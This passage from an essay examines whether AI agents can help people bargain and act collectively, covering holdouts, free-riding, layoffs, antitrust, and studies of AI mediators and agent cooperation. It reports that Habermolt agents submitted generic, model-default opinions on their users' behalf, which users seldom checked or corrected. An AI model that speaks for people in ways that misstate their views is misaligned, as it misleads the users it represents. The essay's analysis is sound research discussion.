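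Krier would also tax people on the price they claim, an idea that goes back to the economist Arnold Harberger. Someone who blocks a building by saying that her home is worth $10 million would pay tax on $10 million. Suppose the tax is 5% a year and a homeowner who would accept $12,000 claims $20,000. She pays $400 more in tax each year but receives $8,000 more if a developer agrees, so exaggerating is worthwhile if the chance of agreement is above 5% a year. The tax therefore works best on claims that people make long before a developer appears. Once a developer has appeared and the chance is 50%, it would take a 50% tax to remove her incentive to exaggerate, and she would owe $6,000 on an honest claim. The tax would also fall hardest on people who love their homes and have little cash.

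Krier's last safeguard requires any group that blocks a project to reimburse the people who lose by it, such as the tenants who would have moved in. That would make homeowners more reluctant to block projects, but it would give the tenants a reason to overstate their losses. It also changes who holds the right, because homeowners could no longer block a project without paying.

Somebody has to write and enforce all these rules. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which Krier builds on, argues that guardrails have to be set up in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people often won't be able to step in.

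### Ten households and a playground

Krier's club also assumes that the homeowners join it. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson 1997, published in a journal in 2000) treats joining as a choice and divides voluntary agreement into two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then those who take part bargain. Even if the bargaining is free and always succeeds, too few people may have chosen to take part.

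Suppose a new playground costs $100 and each of ten households would value it at $20. The households that join split the cost, but everyone can use the playground.

| Households that join | Is it built? | Gain to each that joins | Gain to each that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No, they would only break even | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | Yes | $3.33 | $20 |
| 7 | Yes | $5.71 | $20 |
| 9 | Yes | $8.89 | $20 |
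| 10 | Yes | $10 | – |

If exactly six households join, none of them wants to leave, because the playground would not be built with only five. But every household would rather be one of the four that pay nothing, and they have no obvious way to settle which four. If they all reason alike and can't see each other's choices, each joins at random with the probability that makes joining and staying out equally good, which here is about 24%. Six or more households then join only about 1.5% of the time, and the average household gains 15 cents instead of $10.

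The problem goes away if each household pledges its share and the project goes ahead only when all ten have pledged. Each then pays $10 and gains $10, and nobody can ride free because any refusal ends the project. Software can easily hold the pledges and release the money when the tenth pledge arrives.

The weak point is that the households might not stick to the rule. If nine pledge and one refuses, the nine can still gain $8.89 each by building without the tenth. A household that expects the others to do this will refuse to pledge, and any of the ten could reason this way. The software can return the pledges, but it can't stop the nine from writing a new contract the next day.

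Acting together is harder for larger groups. Suppose 10,000 households each value a park at $20 and it costs $100,000. The smallest group that gains anything has 5,001 members, and each of them gains less than half a cent. Dixit and Olson found some efficient outcomes in their model, but warned that even very small transaction costs would eliminate them, and their remedy was a form of coercion. In the park example, an agent that charged its user one cent to take part would cost more than that user gained.

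Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play the two-stage game in a laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but did somewhat better than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially when there were more players. Letting people talk before they decided did little to help, which is discouraging for agents because easy communication is one of the main things they offer.

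### When every extra person is another veto

In the playground example, everyone knew what the playground was worth to everyone else. Suppose instead that each household knows only its own value, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $30, and the cost is still $10 per household. The average value is $15, so a large group should nearly always build. If the households share the cost equally and each can refuse, on average two out of three will agree. The chance that all ten households in a group of ten agree is 1.7%, and the chance that all fifty in a group of fifty agree is less than one in 600 million.

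Charging people according to how much they want the playground doesn't solve this, because a household that values it at $28 would save money by reporting $3. With only three households, that lie might stop the playground from being built, so each household has a reason to be honest. With 10,000, one lie almost certainly won't affect whether it gets built, so nobody will pay much more than the least interested household does, and the project won't raise enough money.

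Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups in which everyone must agree and each person's value is private and independent of the others'. They proved that the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows, however people bargain. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that the project is worthwhile.

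Adding people makes it harder for a group to agree, though it makes trading in a market easier. More buyers and sellers helped people trade used books because someone who met a stubborn partner could find another. Neighbors planning a playground can't replace a household that refuses, and each extra household is one more that can refuse. So if the law gives every resident near Krier's factory a veto, the coalition of 10,000 will have more trouble agreeing than a coalition of ten would, however quickly its agents can talk.

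The solution to holdouts is to give up the veto. In Singapore, for example, owners of about 80% of an older block of flats can sell the whole building over the objections of the rest, subject to official approval. As a result, some people lose a home they would not have sold at that price.

### Bargaining over layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) concluded in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would still replace too many people even if each worker had an AI agent to bargain over automation.

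In their model, workers are also customers. Suppose ten firms sell to the same public. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30 a day, but the worker then spends $50 a day less on the ten firms' products. The firm that made the cut loses only $5 of those sales, so it comes out $25 ahead while its rivals lose $45 between them. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves $30 but loses $50 in sales, leaving it $20 a day worse off. A firm that alone kept its worker would do even worse, losing $45 a day because of the other nine firms' cuts.

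Workers' agents could negotiate severance pay, which would make replacing people less profitable and give those who lose their jobs more to spend. But most of the damage falls on rival firms, which aren't part of the negotiation. The firms could bargain with one another instead, but a coalition of five would take account of only half the damage, and the five outside it would carry on as before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is "incentive compatibility, not transaction costs". They recommend taxing each automated task by the amount of harm it does to other firms, which would be $45 a day in this example.

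I think the contrast is a little too sharp. The paper argues that an agreement among all the firms would fail partly because firms can't see how far their rivals have automated and cheating is hard to detect in a large group. Attestation might lower these enforcement costs, but each firm would still do best if all the others signed and it didn't. The model also assumes that people who lose their jobs don't soon find others that pay as well. If they found better ones, the same reasoning would mean that firms automate too little. The paper doesn't measure which is happening.

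### Who starts with the right

The problem the residents near the factory face depends on who has the legal right to begin with. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory needs their consent, and any of them can hold out. If the factory has a right to emit, the residents must raise money to stop it, and each can leave the others to pay. An agent that helps with holdouts may be no use for getting everyone to contribute.

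Starting rights also matter because people differ in wealth. A tenant may be unable to afford a right that she would never have sold if she had started with it. Or suppose a company can build its factory near either of two towns, each with 10,000 residents. People in the richer town would want $3,000 each to accept the pollution and people in the poorer one $200, so the company pays the poorer town $2 million instead of paying the richer one $30 million. The people of the poorer town are better off by their own judgment, and they may well prefer this to the old arrangement, in which a company could pollute their town without paying. But if every company makes the same calculation, most of the pollution ends up where people most need the money.

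Krier accepts this and calls the starting allocation "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that courts and legislatures have already established. People would then negotiate with money over commercial matters such as delivery routes, and with equal votes over matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. Somebody would still have to decide which method applies, and a factory plainly involves both kinds of matter. Economists haven't settled how far bargaining suits such cases. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) found that six environmental economics textbooks treated the Coase theorem as a curiosity with little practical value, while eight others took a different view.

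Governments pose a further problem, a point Krier credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Contracts hold because courts can enforce them, but no court can reliably enforce a promise against whoever controls the state. Suppose a government offers 10,000 residents $300 a year for twenty years if they accept a waste dump. Once the dump exists, a later government can stop paying. The residents could ask for all the money up front, but a later government could still take it back by raising their taxes.

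Krier hopes that public records of every bargain and automated audits would make breaking such promises politically damaging. They would make broken promises easier to detect, but that helps only where voters or judges can act on the information.

### Groups that may not bargain together

Agents could also help people form groups that competition law forbids. Suppose the independent illustrators in a city have their agents agree on a minimum rate of $50 an hour. Under American law that is generally price-fixing, even though each illustrator has much less bargaining power than the studios that hire her. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of private lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees.

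American antitrust law exempts ordinary union bargaining by employees. If agents lead more people to leave studios and work for themselves, those people may lose the right to bargain as a group just as their agents make it easy to do so. By contrast, the European Commission published guidelines in 2022 that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively over their working conditions.

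Buyers usually have more freedom. Ten households that order solar panels together for a discount are unlikely to interest a regulator, and Olson thought that consumers would sometimes benefit from coalitions against powerful producers. The legal risk grows if one company's agents buy for a third of a market and agree on a maximum price. The low price could then drive out suppliers, and the company running the agents would have the kind of power that the coalition was meant to resist.

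### Helping groups to agree

There is more evidence about agents helping people work out a common position. Doing this without software can take a very long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an American consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys, which took 20 years to produce a widely praised system.

The Habermas Machine is a mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested in a study published in 2024. The members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the software counts the predicted rankings as votes. The members see the leading statements, choose among them and write criticisms, and the machine then revises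 its drafts.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The paper also reports the scholar Volpe's objection that steering a discussion towards consensus can conflict with the purpose of the discussion. There is also a practical limit, since everyone still has to write an opinion and read the replies, and each question took a group about 15 minutes.

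Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Habermolt*. On their public website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions without asking the user. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. The user can correct any of this later.

By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, but the opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745 within a discussion, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and the people who completed one may hold more unusual views, so the comparison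 isn't conclusive, but it suggests that an agent with little information about its user's views tends to give the model's default opinion.

Users rarely caught such errors. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the rest were probably satisfied, and others probably never looked. The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges scored how actionable they were for a policymaker at 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, where 2 meant a direction without specifics. A statement that names who must do what by when will always lose some supporters.

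Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people whether they liked having an agent speak for them. In their trial, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety, and each person tried three methods. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they discussed the budget themselves with four AI participants, 6.9 when an agent discussed it for them after a short interview, and 6.1 when they told their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

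Having an agent therefore closed about half the gap between telling one AI and taking part in person. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire it closed 68%, and people rated the agent's discussion about as fair as their own. One participant wrote that the agent seemed to have been "steamrolled". The trial did not include a humans-only discussion. When the researchers asked people to imagine one, half said they would prefer it to using an agent.

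Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people and measured how close the final budget came to each person's wishes. Agents had more influence if their users told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5.

If everybody learns these tricks, nobody gains influence and the discussions get longer. Organisers could limit message length, rotate the speaking order and run every agent on the same model. The main remaining problem would then be the instructions about cooperation. Some users may also mislead their own agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to study how people might strategically reveal their preferences to an AI that represents them.

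### Will agents pay their share?

The trials show that agents can make it easier to find out what people think, inform them and draft a text. But no participants had to pay for the result, so the trials don't test Olson's problem.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Six agents each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The target was 120 units, so an equal share was 20 each. If the pool reached the target, every agent kept what it had left, and if it fell short, they all risked losing what remained.

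Four of the five models gave about an equal share whenever there was any risk of loss. But four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and giving could only cost them money, so they seem to have been following a habit of fairness rather than working out what was in their own interest. When the researchers told the agents that only their own payoff mattered, most gave less in the zero-risk game, and an agent's owner could give it the same instruction.

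Groups that gave exactly their share also had no margin for error. If five agents give 20 units each and the sixth skips the last round, the pool reaches only 118. With a 50% risk, the five expect to keep 10 units each instead of 20. The sixth expects to keep 11, so it also loses by skipping the round, but slightly less than the others.

Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when people copy whoever does best. When the copying took place within a single group of six, the model that gave the least won out and groups failed more often. In a larger population that mixed at random, a model that gave exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. So people who compare their agent's results only with their neighbours' may end up with a less generous agent than people who compare more widely.

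Handing the decision to software in advance can help groups act together. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar game in which people chose or programmed an agent to play for them. Their groups reached the target significantly more often, apparently because nobody could change course in anger. This depends on people being unable to change their agent's instructions during the game, but most real products let them do so.

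People also don't seem to treat AI partners very differently from human ones when sharing costs. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players' contributions to a common pot declined over ten rounds in much the same way whether they thought their partners were people or AI.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who gains

The ten households could do better by agreeing, before they know which projects will come up, that a project goes ahead if at least six of them vote for it and that all ten share the cost. If each household's value for each project is again between $0 and $30 and its share of the cost is $10, projects pass 79% of the time. The average household gains about $4.60 per project, compared with 17 cents when everyone has a veto. A household that values one playground at $4 loses $6 on it, but it has a reason to sign because it can expect to gain overall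 over the years.

Agents would make such a rule more practical. Few people would study forty small projects a year, but an agent could vote on the obvious ones and ask its user about the rest. The Habermolt results are a reason to have it ask fairly often, because ten agents that use the same model to guess what their users want may all make the same mistake, which the vote would not correct.

A household could refuse to sign but still benefit from what the others build. American housing developers avoid this by writing membership of a homeowners' association into the deeds before they sell the first house, so every buyer has to join. The 10,000 residents near the factory already own or rent their homes, and no agent can make them join. Their town can hold a vote and then tax all of them, including those who voted against it.
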